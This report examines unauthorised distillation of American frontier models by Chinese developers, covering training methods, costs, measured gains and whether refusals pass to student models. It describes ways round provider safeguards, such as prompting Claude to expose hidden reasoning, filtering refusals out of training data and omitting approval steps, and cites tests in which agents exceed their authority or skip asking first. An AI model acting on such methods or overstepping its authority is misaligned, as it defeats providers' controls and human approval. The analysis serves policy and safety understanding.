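# Distillation of frontier AI capabilities into unrestricted models by state-linked developers

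## What distillation is and which safeguards are at stake

Distillation is a method of training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to make small, cheap models that can do some of what a large, expensive one does. Since early 2025, American AI companies, and later the US government, have accused DeepSeek and other Chinese developers of training student models on the outputs of American models without permission.

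That dispute is partly about money and credit and partly about safety. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train their models to refuse some requests, and they add further checks when they sell access to them. A student model might acquire the teacher's skills without these safeguards. Its developer would then have a capable model with only the restrictions it chose to add, and a government with close ties to the developer may be able to use the model too.

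### Teachers, students and the text between them

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it responds to text. Training changes these numbers. In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a model that already has a general command of language and trains it further to reproduce example answers. People can write these answers, but when another model, called the teacher, writes them, the fine-tuning is distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without example answers to copy, a person or a program scores its attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. A teacher can also invent the tasks or grade the attempts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes both uses among the requests it attributes to Chinese developers.

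Many current models also write out a step-by-step reasoning trace before they answer. These traces are valuable training material because a student can imitate the method as well as the result. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) describes fine-tuning on traces as a recent extension of fine-tuning on answers, meant to improve the student's reasoning. Providers usually hide the traces or show only a summary.

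Distillation can use a modest amount of text. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes a November 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method was attractive because each hard problem needs only one expensive query to the American model, and the answer can be reused in training indefinitely.

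Plenty of distillation is uncontroversial. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper versions for customers, and some license another company's model for the purpose. In June 2026 Apple's vice-president for AI, Amar Subramanya, said that four of the five new models behind Siri and Apple's other AI features were trained on Apple's own data and then "refined using outputs from Gemini frontier models", as quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026). Google, which develops Gemini, had agreed to the arrangement. AppleInsider's *Apple's new Foundation Models don't contain a drop of Gemini* (2026) also describes distillation as the final step in refining Apple's own models, so people who use the new Siri are using models trained on Gemini's outputs rather than Gemini itself.

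The first difference between the Apple case and the disputed ones is permission. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms are similar. Distillation is unauthorized when it breaks the terms of the teacher model's provider. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" more narrowly, as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to extract a model's capabilities and replicate them without authorization. A small academic project could breach the terms without meeting that definition. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the campaigns "malicious" in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), though they too accept that distillation itself is a legitimate technique. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China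 dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, that a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral method used by developers everywhere, including American ones.

### Copying answers is not stealing weights

An outside distiller never sees the teacher's parameters. *SODA* (2026), a paper on distilling from closed models, describes a distiller who has only a set of prompts and the text that the teacher wrote in reply to each. The distiller cannot see the teacher's internal states or the probabilities it gave to other possible words. Researchers call this black-box distillation. In white-box distillation, the developer can also use those probabilities and internal states, which in practice requires the cooperation of the teacher's owner. Apple's arrangement may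 be closer to white-box distillation. According to The Decoder's *Apple gets full Gemini access and uses distillation*, which relays a report by The Information, Apple runs Gemini with full access inside its own data centres. However, the training material that the article mentions is still text, namely answers and reasoning traces.

Someone who steals a model's weights immediately has its full capabilities, along with its refusals, because the same weights produce both. The thief has to remove the refusals through further training. A distiller starts with a different model and trains it on the teacher model's answers, which requires computing power and produces only an approximation; Reuters notes that the process cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. But the distiller chooses which questions to ask and which answers to keep, and can therefore leave refusals out of the training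 set.

### Where a provider's safeguards sit

What people loosely call a model's safeguards are several separate things, and most of them are not in the model.

- Trained refusals sit in the weights. The provider trains the model to decline certain requests, and the tendency stays with the model wherever it runs, until someone trains it away.
- System instructions are text that goes ahead of the user's message and sets out the model's role and rules. The software sends them afresh with each request, and they leave the weights unchanged.
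- Classifiers are separate models that inspect requests or answers and flag or block some of them.
- Approval steps belong to the software that runs an agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on files, accounts or machines. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes such software for scientific computing. It shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or a no, and it does so for every job submission even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.
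- Account rules settle who may use the model at all. Anthropic offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, and it can require users to verify their identity.

Providers use several layers of safeguards because no single layer catches everything. Anthropic describes two cases in which researchers used Claude to catalogue or redesign venoms and toxins, work that could lead to painkillers or to poisons. The company's biological classifier hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because the classifier is meant to keep novices away from known weapons and cannot reliably detect a user's intent in highly technical work. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 under a separate safeguard, its rules on which regions it serves.

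Trained refusals are the only safeguard on the list that can appear in the text a student model learns from. When a model declines a request, it writes a refusal, and a student trained on enough refusals may learn to refuse too. System instructions can affect an answer but aren't part of it, and customers who connect their own software to a model usually write their own instructions. When a classifier blocks a request, the distiller gets no answer to train the student on. Approval prompts come from the software around the model, and account rules never appear in an exchange.

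Anthropic's statements do not distinguish trained refusals from other safeguards. In February 2026 it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards, and by September it wrote that the safeguards "do not transfer". This is true by construction for classifiers, approval steps and account rules, but for trained refusals it is an empirical claim. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the answer and gave no measurement of refusals to support the claim.

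### Refusing and asking first

Refusal is when a model declines a request that its developer trained it to treat as harmful, such as a request for help making a pathogen more contagious. The user's approval makes no difference, since the user made the request.

Authorization behaviour means that a model stops to get human approval before a consequential action, then stays within what the human approved. The action may be harmless in itself. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a test of when agents should check with the user, gives the example of a user telling an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable reading of the instruction, but the agent should ask before deleting it permanently.

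Pochampally separates four responses that other tests tend to merge: acting, asking for permission, asking for a missing fact, and refusing. An agent that asks "Which of the two files do you mean?" is missing a fact, but "May I permanently delete this?" is a request for permission and can be the right question even when the agent knows every relevant fact. Three people labelled the test's 156 scenarios, and a majority agreed on 149. They marked 71 of those as cases for asking permission and only one as a case for refusing. The vote was two to one on 70 of the 149, so the line between acting and asking is a matter of judgment.

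The results also suggest that the models that would serve as teachers do not reliably ask for approval before acting, and a student cannot learn caution from a teacher that does not show it. All ten models in the study stopped to ask less often when doing a task with tools than when judging somebody else's proposed action. In one model the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. Three of the models, tested on cases with explicit written rules, followed the rules almost perfectly, so the weakness lies in cases where nobody has specified what needs approval. Pochampally also cites a separate test, AuthorizationBench, in which agents exceeded their authority in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs.

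A deployed agent's restraint comes partly from the model and partly from the approval steps around it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company software, separates an agent's ability to start an operation from the organization's authority to approve it. For sensitive actions, such as permanently blocking a bank account, the software suspends the operation until a person answers. A rejection ends the operation, and if nobody answers, it either ends or stays on hold. Whoever runs the software chooses these settings. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) notes that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five permission levels, from prompting the user before anything dangerous to skipping approval entirely. A developer with its own student model writes its own software and can omit the approval steps, leaving only what the model itself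 learned about asking for approval.

### Why this matters for the use of force

Governments have always needed people to carry out force for them, and those people can refuse. A soldier can refuse to fire, and a police clerk can stall over a list of names or tell a journalist about it. Most people obey most of the time, but a government that knows some might not has a reason to hold back certain orders. Software that does the same work removes this check unless it can also refuse. Anthropic raised a version of this worry in February 2026, when it warned that foreign developers could put unprotected capabilities into military, intelligence and surveillance systems. It did not report in that warning that any had done so.

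Refusal and authorization behaviour check different parties. When a model refuses to pick dissidents out of camera footage, it checks whoever gave the order. Stopping for approval checks the model itself, and restrains the government only indirectly, by keeping a person at the point of decision who might say no. A commander could well want a model that never refuses but always asks, since few commanders like weapons that act without their approval. The loss of refusals therefore does not imply the loss of authorization behaviour, and each needs its own evidence. Approval can also become less effective even if the model keeps asking for it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns of "approval fatigue", in which users click through by reflex, and an officer who confirms several hundred proposals in a shift is a weaker check than one who confirms three.

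A refusal that a private American company has trained into its model reflects that company's policy, and no army has a duty to follow it. A state with competent developers can also train a model without refusals from the start, so it does not need to distil anyone else's. These seem to be fair reasons not to give the loss of these refusals much weight. Distillation still matters to the extent that it gets such a state a more capable model, or gets it one sooner.

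### What "state-linked" can mean

A developer can have ties to a state in several ways, and they support different conclusions. A government may own shares in the company or hold a seat on its board, which gives it some say in what the company does. It may also designate the company officially, for example by naming it to a national programme. The law may require the company to assist the security services on demand, but this duty usually applies to every firm in the country, so it cannot show that one developer is closer to the state than another. The armed forces and police may be customers, which shows that they use the model but not that the state directs the company.

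Use of a model by state-affiliated users is weaker evidence that its developer is state-linked than a contract is. If use alone were enough, Anthropic would qualify. Anthropic describes a user it assessed as likely affiliated with the Chinese military, who loaded surveillance data on one person into what the user thought was a Chinese company's chatbot. According to Anthropic, that company was secretly forwarding such requests to Claude.

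The dispute also involves two looser relations, government encouragement and government awareness, neither of which amounts to a tie between the state and a particular developer. Reuters found that Chinese government documents promote distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through industry, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. NSA, CISA and FBI write that the campaigns they describe took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", but a government can know about a campaign without having ordered it.

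Some of the remaining questions call for experiments: how much of a teacher model's ability a student model gains from answers alone, and whether the student also learns the teacher's refusals and its habit of asking before acting. Others concern particular companies: what the accusers have shown about DeepSeek and the other accused developers, how the accused have replied, and which ties to the Chinese state and military are on record. The last question is whether, if the danger is real, providers and governments can do much about it by detecting the harvesting, altering the answers, or closing off access.

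## How a student is trained on a teacher's outputs and how much capability it gains

To distil a skill from another company's model, a developer chooses tasks that require the skill, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and fine-tunes its student on the rest. Reinforcement learning usually follows, sometimes with the teacher as grader. Experiments show that a student can gain a great deal this way in mathematics and programming. It is far less certain how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation, because outsiders cannot separate its effect from that of the companies' own research.

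### Building the training set

The tasks determine what the student can learn, so a distiller who wants a better programming model sends the teacher programming problems. Good tasks are scarce. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute, writes in *How distillation is used today* that getting them is often the hardest part. Besides the question, a programming task needs a copy of the software project for the model to work on and tests that show whether its change succeeded. Models can help build these too. According to Anthropic, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi replayed its own users' coding sessions to Claude and had Claude reconstruct the software environments those users had been working in.

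The teacher then answers each task, sometimes several times. Lambert thinks the answers would be very hard to train on without the reasoning traces, which providers usually hide. Anthropic alleges that Alibaba got around the hidden traces by adding a fixed instruction to every request that made Claude write its reasoning between text tags before answering. Alibaba then allegedly converted the saved text into fine-tuning examples.

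Some of the teacher's answers will be wrong. A program can check the final number in a mathematics problem against the known solution, and it can test code by running it. A legal summary or a translation needs a judge, which may be another model. The Straits Times cites an April 2025 paper in which Alibaba's researchers describe using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, then refining and scoring the responses before training smaller Qwen models on them.

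*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists four jobs a teacher can do: write training material, supply reasoning traces, clean data and grade a student's attempts. Cleaning data can take more requests than collecting it. Anthropic attributes over three million exchanges in ten days to Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, and most of them were for cleaning outputs that Zhipu had already harvested. The number of exchanges in a campaign is therefore a poor guide to the number of training examples it produced.

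### What fine-tuning minimizes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position the student gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fine-tuning compares these probabilities with what the teacher actually wrote. For one task x and the teacher's answer y, made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the quantity to minimize is

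L = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the student's probability for the teacher's token, given the task and everything the teacher wrote up to that point. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5, the token adds about 0.7 to the total. If it gave it only 0.01, the token adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters to bring the sum down over the whole set of examples, so the largest corrections come where the student least expected the teacher's choice. Researchers call this sequence-level distillation, and it needs no special software.

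The formula applies equally to a clever step in a proof and a verbal habit, so a student learns either one if it occurs often enough in the teacher's text. Lambert gives this as the reason Chinese models sometimes introduce themselves as Claude.

The name "distillation" comes from a different procedure. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a small network to match all the probabilities that a large one gave to the possible answers, including the wrong ones. Applied to a language model, the quantity to minimize becomes

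L = − Σₜ Σᵥ q(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) log p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary and q is the teacher's probability for it. Suppose that the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The teacher might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.97, "Sydney" 0.02 and "bicycle" almost nothing. Someone who has only the text sees "Canberra". Someone with the full distribution also learns that Sydney is a natural mistake and bicycle is not, and gets information of this sort at every position in every answer. Hinton and his colleagues also flattened the distributions during training, so that the small probabilities counted for more.

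An outside distiller usually has only black-box access, which Lambert points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* rules out the original technique. He prefers to call the present practice training on synthetic data. A distiller can recover part of the missing probability information by asking the same question many times and seeing how the answers vary, but must pay for every answer. Even with full access, two companies' models often divide text into different tokens, so their probabilities can't be compared directly.

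### Reinforcement learning and the teacher as grader

Fine-tuning teaches a student to continue the teacher's text, but in use the student has to continue its own, including mistakes that rarely appear in the teacher's answers. Reinforcement learning trains the student on its own text. For mathematics and code, developers mostly use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the student's many attempts at each problem.

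Reinforcement learning only works if some of the student's attempts succeed. If a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 tries, for example, a batch of 16 attempts has about a 1.6% chance of including even one success, and nearly all the computing power is wasted. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, that chance rises to about 81%, and the student can then learn from its own successes. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a researcher at Zyphra, an AI company that itself distils from other models, calls distilled text "cold-start data" and credits reinforcement learning with the real leaps in capability. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that small students trained first by distillation and then by reinforcement learning beat students trained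 by either method alone.

Distillation does little to reduce the computing power this second stage needs. Lambert notes that most of the computing power in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and the student has to generate those attempts itself.

The teacher can still help as a grader. Checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, to use CNAS's example, but checking whether a model has translated a large program into another programming language with every feature intact takes a very capable grader. The developer can also have the teacher explain its grading. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI companies, describes prompts that make the teacher set out its criteria, how it finds errors and how it weighs them against each other. That explanation is also a reasoning trace the developer can train on.

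Developers may not use outside graders much. A hypothetical run with 10,000 tasks, 16 attempts at each and ten passes through the set would need 1.6 million gradings. When Anthropic first accused DeepSeek, in February 2026, it counted about 150,000 exchanges, only some of which were for grading. Lambert thinks that is enough for an experiment or to start developing the company's own grader. He says using the strongest American models as graders throughout a run would cost too much and bring only a modest improvement, because model graders are messy to work with.

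### What the answers cost

Much of the method's appeal is that the teacher's text is cheap. As an illustration, one million answers of 5,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, would total 5 billion tokens and cost $100,000. That scale is realistic for a serious project. CNAS cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the whole fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was 6.4 billion tokens, which would cost $128,000 at the same price.

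DeepSeek put the cost of training V3, the model on which it built R1, at about $5.6 million. The $100,000 for the teacher's answers is less than 2% of that, and less than 0.1% of the cost of a frontier training run today, which CNAS puts at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the answers are only part of what a distiller needs to make a model. It also needs a pre-trained student, computing power for fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning, and engineers who can do this work. The $100,000 also excludes the cost of the tasks, the text sent to the teacher, and the answers that fail the filter. In agentic work, input can exceed output because each new step may send the whole history of the job back to the model.

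Other omitted factors would lower the cost. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that the Chinese companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. A flat-price monthly subscription can yield far more text than the same money would buy at per-token prices.

Larger campaigns cost more. Lambert estimated that the exchanges Anthropic reported in February totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens, nearly all of them collected by two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax. At $20 per million tokens, that would cost $3 million to $8 million, which is still cheap for a company that cannot buy enough chips. Lambert thinks the Chinese companies use American models to get more computing power, because getting into a banned service is much easier than smuggling in and installing tens of thousands of processors.

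The three agencies call DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training V3 misleading because it omits "the true cost" of the distilled data. If they mean what DeepSeek paid for answers, the omission looks small, since even 20 billion tokens would have cost $400,000 at the price above. It is much larger if they mean what DeepSeek would have had to spend to produce equally good data without American models. The figure also covers only computing time and excludes earlier research and trial runs, as DeepSeek said when it published it. Those exclusions probably matter more than the price of any text it bought.

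### Measured gains

In an early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned student models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the students' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge and programming, the students closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training set covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style but were often wrong. More imitation data helped little, while a larger base model helped a good deal, so the researchers advised open developers to focus on improving base models.

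Two years later DeepSeek obtained much larger gains with reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fine-tuned six smaller models, from the Qwen and Llama families, on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning examples written by an intermediate version of R1. The students received no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a long run of reinforcement learning and no distilled examples. The table compares this model with the distilled student of the same size and with R1 itself. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

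| Test | 32-billion model, reinforcement learning only | 32-billion model, distilled from R1 | R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

On the competition problems, the distilled student scored more than 25 points higher than the other 32-billion-parameter model and about seven points below a teacher some twenty times its size. Its gains were smaller on science questions, which require knowledge as well as method, and a few hundred thousand worked solutions can supply only a limited amount of knowledge.

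DeepSeek trained its students on full reasoning that it had filtered for correctness, whereas the 2023 students were trained on short chat answers. DeepSeek's students were also far stronger to begin with. Their pre-training had probably covered most of the necessary mathematics, and they needed to learn how to work through a long problem. The two results are therefore compatible, and both are consistent with the idea that distillation brings out and organizes ability the student already has the basis for, but is a poor way to give it knowledge it lacks.

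The experiment also overstates an outside distiller's prospects in one respect. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it could see every trace in full and generate as many answers as it wanted. A company that distills Claude or GPT has to extract the traces or make do with summaries. DeepSeek also cautioned that while distillation is an economical way to improve a small model, going beyond the best existing models may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

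A stronger teacher doesn't reliably make a better student. Lambert reports many cases in which answers from a particular teacher unexpectedly made a student worse. The builders of the leading open training recipes have had trouble switching to the strongest available teachers, and often get better results from a smaller one. So a distiller with access to the best American model still has to do research to use it well.

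Little evidence has been published for recent frontier models. In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that, in its own research, distillation gave "significant uplift" in agentic work, programming and reasoning with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected. If this is right, the companies collected more than enough exchanges to matter. But Anthropic did not publish the size of the gain, the number of exchanges, the student model, the tests, or whether reinforcement learning followed. A weak student with no reasoning training could improve enormously under conditions that would barely improve one of Alibaba's current models. Anthropic also evaluated distillation for its August 2026 risk report. According to Javaheri and colleagues, it measured the student straight after distillation, which is weak evidence about the finished model that a competent company would build.

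Anthropic also claims that a student distilled from a frontier model can help someone achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contain little on those subjects. It proposes that general reasoning ability carries over from one subject to another. This is plausible, since better reasoning in mathematics should help somewhat in finding a software flaw. It would also mean that a provider cannot protect dangerous skills merely by blocking questions about them. However, the student would still need knowledge of the subject, presumably from its own pre-training, and Anthropic gave no figures for this result either.

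### How much of Chinese progress comes from distillation

The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of model development at the Chinese companies they name, rather than a supplement. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason the gap was narrowing. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations disagreed, telling Reuters that it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. China's commerce ministry denies the agencies' allegations and says American companies have "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to Reuters reporting cited in ITPro's *What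 is AI distillation?*.

The agencies base their "critical core" claim on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They report that six companies together collected billions of tokens over millions of exchanges. That total is in the range of ordinary fine-tuning sets. R1's had an estimated 6.4 billion tokens, and the set for Olmo 3, an open model from Lambert's institute, had 20 billion. Harvesting on this scale is good evidence that a company meant to train on the answers, but it cannot show how much of the finished model's ability came from them.

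CNAS also argues from scale, but overstates it. It says each company's portion of Lambert's 150 to 400 billion tokens would exceed R1's entire fine-tuning set "by orders of magnitude". An equal three-way split gives 50 to 133 billion tokens each, or roughly eight to twenty times the R1 set. The split was also very unequal. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, at the 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange Lambert assumed, come to less than 4 billion tokens. Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. Anthropic has since reported much higher counts, especially for Alibaba, which weakens this part of his case, since he was judging only what it had disclosed by February.

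The agencies list the American models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, after that period ended. DeepSeek did update both models during 2025, and the agencies may mean those versions. The list still cannot explain the original R1, whose release in January 2025 first persuaded many people that China had nearly caught up.

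The agencies write that Moonshot extracted significant data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, Fable 5 came out only 37 days before Kimi K3. Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect unlikely. Five weeks would be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly enough to collect the data, fine-tune and then repeat the long reinforcement learning that builds on it. Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models. In the one batch of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic breaks down, the vast majority of requests went to Opus models.

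Lambert concludes that distillation is not "a crucial factor" in what the Chinese companies achieve after pre-training, though he accepts that the amount of text taken by Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model. He thinks the benefit is greatest when a company enters a field where it has no training pipeline of its own, because a quick set of frontier answers can produce a massive gain there. He says the benefit is shrinking elsewhere because reinforcement learning now contributes more of the final performance than it used to. The writer at Zyphra goes further and thinks that losing access to American teacher models would not hamper the Chinese companies much.

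The best evidence for that view is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained alongside R1. DeepSeek started from the pre-trained V3 and used only reinforcement learning, without worked reasoning examples. The model's score on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The Zyphra writer concedes that the method was less efficient and the result slightly odd, as R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. Yet the model learned to reason well without a fine-tuning stage that could have included distilled answers. Some doubt remains about the base model, because by 2024 the public web contained plenty of text written by ChatGPT, and any developer who trained on the web took some of it in.

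CNAS replies, in effect, that companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to such trouble for nothing. It also points to China's underdeveloped industry for expert-written training data. American companies pay firms such as Scale AI to have mathematicians, doctors and programmers write out solutions, and CNAS suspects that Chinese developers rely on Claude and GPT instead. The Zyphra writer agrees that they do, but argues that China has plenty of experts and that its developers use American models because they are cheaper and easier than hiring people.

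Both could be right, since a company may use distillation heavily and still be able to replace it at a higher price. "Critical core" suggests that the company could not do without distillation. To support that claim, the accusers would need to show what happens when the company loses access to the teacher's outputs. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since the two sceptics work at organizations that train on other models' outputs and the leading accusers sell the models allegedly being distilled.

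The gap between American and Chinese models has several possible explanations, so it doesn't establish how much capability distillation adds. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October 2026 by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington research group, tracks the gap using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The index combines results from more than 50 tests into one score. By SCSP's approximate readings of the index, the best Chinese model trailed the best American one by 26 points in September 2023 and by three in January 2025, when R1 appeared. By November 2025 the gap had grown again to about nine points. A later comparison gives Claude Fable 5 a score of 163 and Kimi K3 a score of 158.

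The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024", so the campaigns overlap with only the last months of the large narrowing in the gap. The gap then widened during a year in which the harvesting allegedly continued. Distillation may still have contributed to the narrowing, since developers may have trained on American models' answers earlier without anyone noticing. The gap may have widened in 2025 because American companies moved faster. SCSP cautions that convergence does not establish causation, and it acknowledges Chinese engineering gains. It takes its counts of harvested exchanges from Anthropic and labels them as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

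Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. By SCSP's figures, the American frontier rose about 21 points between January 2025 and Fable 5's release in June 2026. At that pace, the five-point gap between Fable 5 and Kimi K3 represents roughly four months. This estimate is for the summer of 2026, and American companies have released stronger models since then. The gap may be similar in some fields even by the accusers' account. The House committees cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest model builds software exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier.

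A clean measurement of how much capability distillation adds would require training the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. CNAS, which considers distillation a serious threat, acknowledges that outside analysts don't have the Chinese company's base model, its private training data, or the harvested answers, which are scattered across several American providers. The training runs would also cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing models' strengths and weaknesses can't replace this experiment. Chinese models do relatively well on programming and science tests and worse on abstract puzzles, but one would expect that pattern whether they had copied the skills that are easiest to harvest or their developers had spent scarce computing power on the skills that customers pay for.

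Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and money, especially when they started on a new kind of task, but the available evidence doesn't prove that they depend on it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a company catch up, and that overtaking them requires better algorithms and data of its own. The White House similarly says that copies fall short of the original. But reinforcement learning can make a student better than its teacher at a particular skill. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, gives the cybersecurity abilities of Zhipu's GLM 5.1 as an example. Distillation would therefore mostly give a state-linked developer with good engineers an earlier start, and what its model could eventually do would depend on the training it added afterwards.

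## Whether refusals pass from teacher to student

A student model learns to refuse if its training data contain refusals. A developer who harvests a teacher's answers to mathematics and programming problems collects very few refusals, so by default the student doesn't inherit them. The developer can choose to pass them on, and in one experiment 1,000 examples were enough to make a large difference.

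Anthropic's claim that its safeguards "do not transfer" is only about whether the student learns to refuse from the teacher. The finished model's behavior also depends on any refusals the student already had, which further training can weaken, and on the capabilities it gains. It may become capable of things the teacher would have refused to help with, even if the teacher never answered a dangerous question.

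### What harvested answers teach about refusing

Fine-tuning makes the teacher's words more probable in the student. Before that, the developer decides which answers to keep, and this choice can go into the formula. For a task x and a teacher's answer y, the quantity to minimize is

L = − k(x, y) log p(y | x)

where p is the probability the student gives to the whole answer, and k is 1 if the developer's filter keeps the answer and 0 if it discards it. A discarded answer adds nothing and teaches nothing. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, use a formula of this kind with a filter that keeps only safe answers. A distiller who wants a better programming model might keep only code that passes its tests. A refusal contains no code, so this filter throws it out even if the developer never thought about refusals.

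Most of the harvested tasks would not produce a refusal. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the campaigns it had detected targeted reasoning, tool use, coding and data analysis. Claude has no reason to refuse to repair a sorting function, for example. If the training set contains no harmful requests, the formula does not specify how the student should respond to one, so its response will depend on its earlier training and on how it generalizes.

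Refusals are more likely to get into the data when a company harvests its own users' conversations, as Anthropic alleges DeepSeek, Moonshot and Xiaomi did. Some users ask for things Claude declines to do. If one answer in 1,000 were a refusal, a harvest of a million answers would contain 1,000 refusals. They might still have little effect among so many ordinary answers, and the developer could easily search for and delete them. Anthropic hasn't published a count of refusals in the exchanges it attributes to these companies.

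### Distilling refusals on purpose

Training a model to reason often weakens its refusals, and researchers have tried to restore them by distillation. STAR-1, a training set made for this purpose, has 1,000 examples in which a larger teacher reasons about a request, guided by a safety policy. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, on the set. The share of prompts it answered harmfully in StrongReject, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, fell from 36.10% to 7.67%. The student also became somewhat too cautious, refusing 10.80% of harmless requests in another test, up from 1.20%.

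A teacher can pass on refusals through ordinary text, but the result depends heavily on the examples. Training on SafeChain, another set of supposedly safe answers from a larger teacher, raised the same model's rate of harmful answers to 57.51% on StrongReject but lowered it from 52.66% to 47.34% on another test, HarmBench.

ThinkSafe, the method Lee and colleagues propose, uses SafeChain's prompts but has the student write the answers itself. An added instruction tells the student that a prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. A separate model discards any unsafe answers, and the student then trains on the rest without the instruction. This reduced harmful answers on StrongReject to 9.58% while refusals of harmless requests rose only to 2.00%. The researchers think this works because a model that complies with a harmful request may still be able to recognize the harm. A student that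 learned no refusals from its teacher may therefore need only a little more training to start refusing.

They also give a mathematical reason why a model's own refusals suit it better than another model's. KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Suppose that the student p already gives an acceptable answer to a certain prompt a fraction α of the time. For any training target r made up only of acceptable answers,

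KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

where p⁺ is the student's own behaviour with the unacceptable answers removed. The first term is the same whoever writes the refusals. If the student refuses one time in ten, it comes to about 2.3. The second term is zero only when the target matches the student's own acceptable answers, so an outside teacher usually changes the student more than is necessary, and this may damage its other skills.

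STAR-1 reduced reasoning ability only slightly. The average reasoning score of the smallest Qwen3 model fell from 44.95% to 41.69%, but the score of the 1.7-billion-parameter model barely changed. A company that wanted its distilled model to refuse harmful requests would not have to give up much capability.

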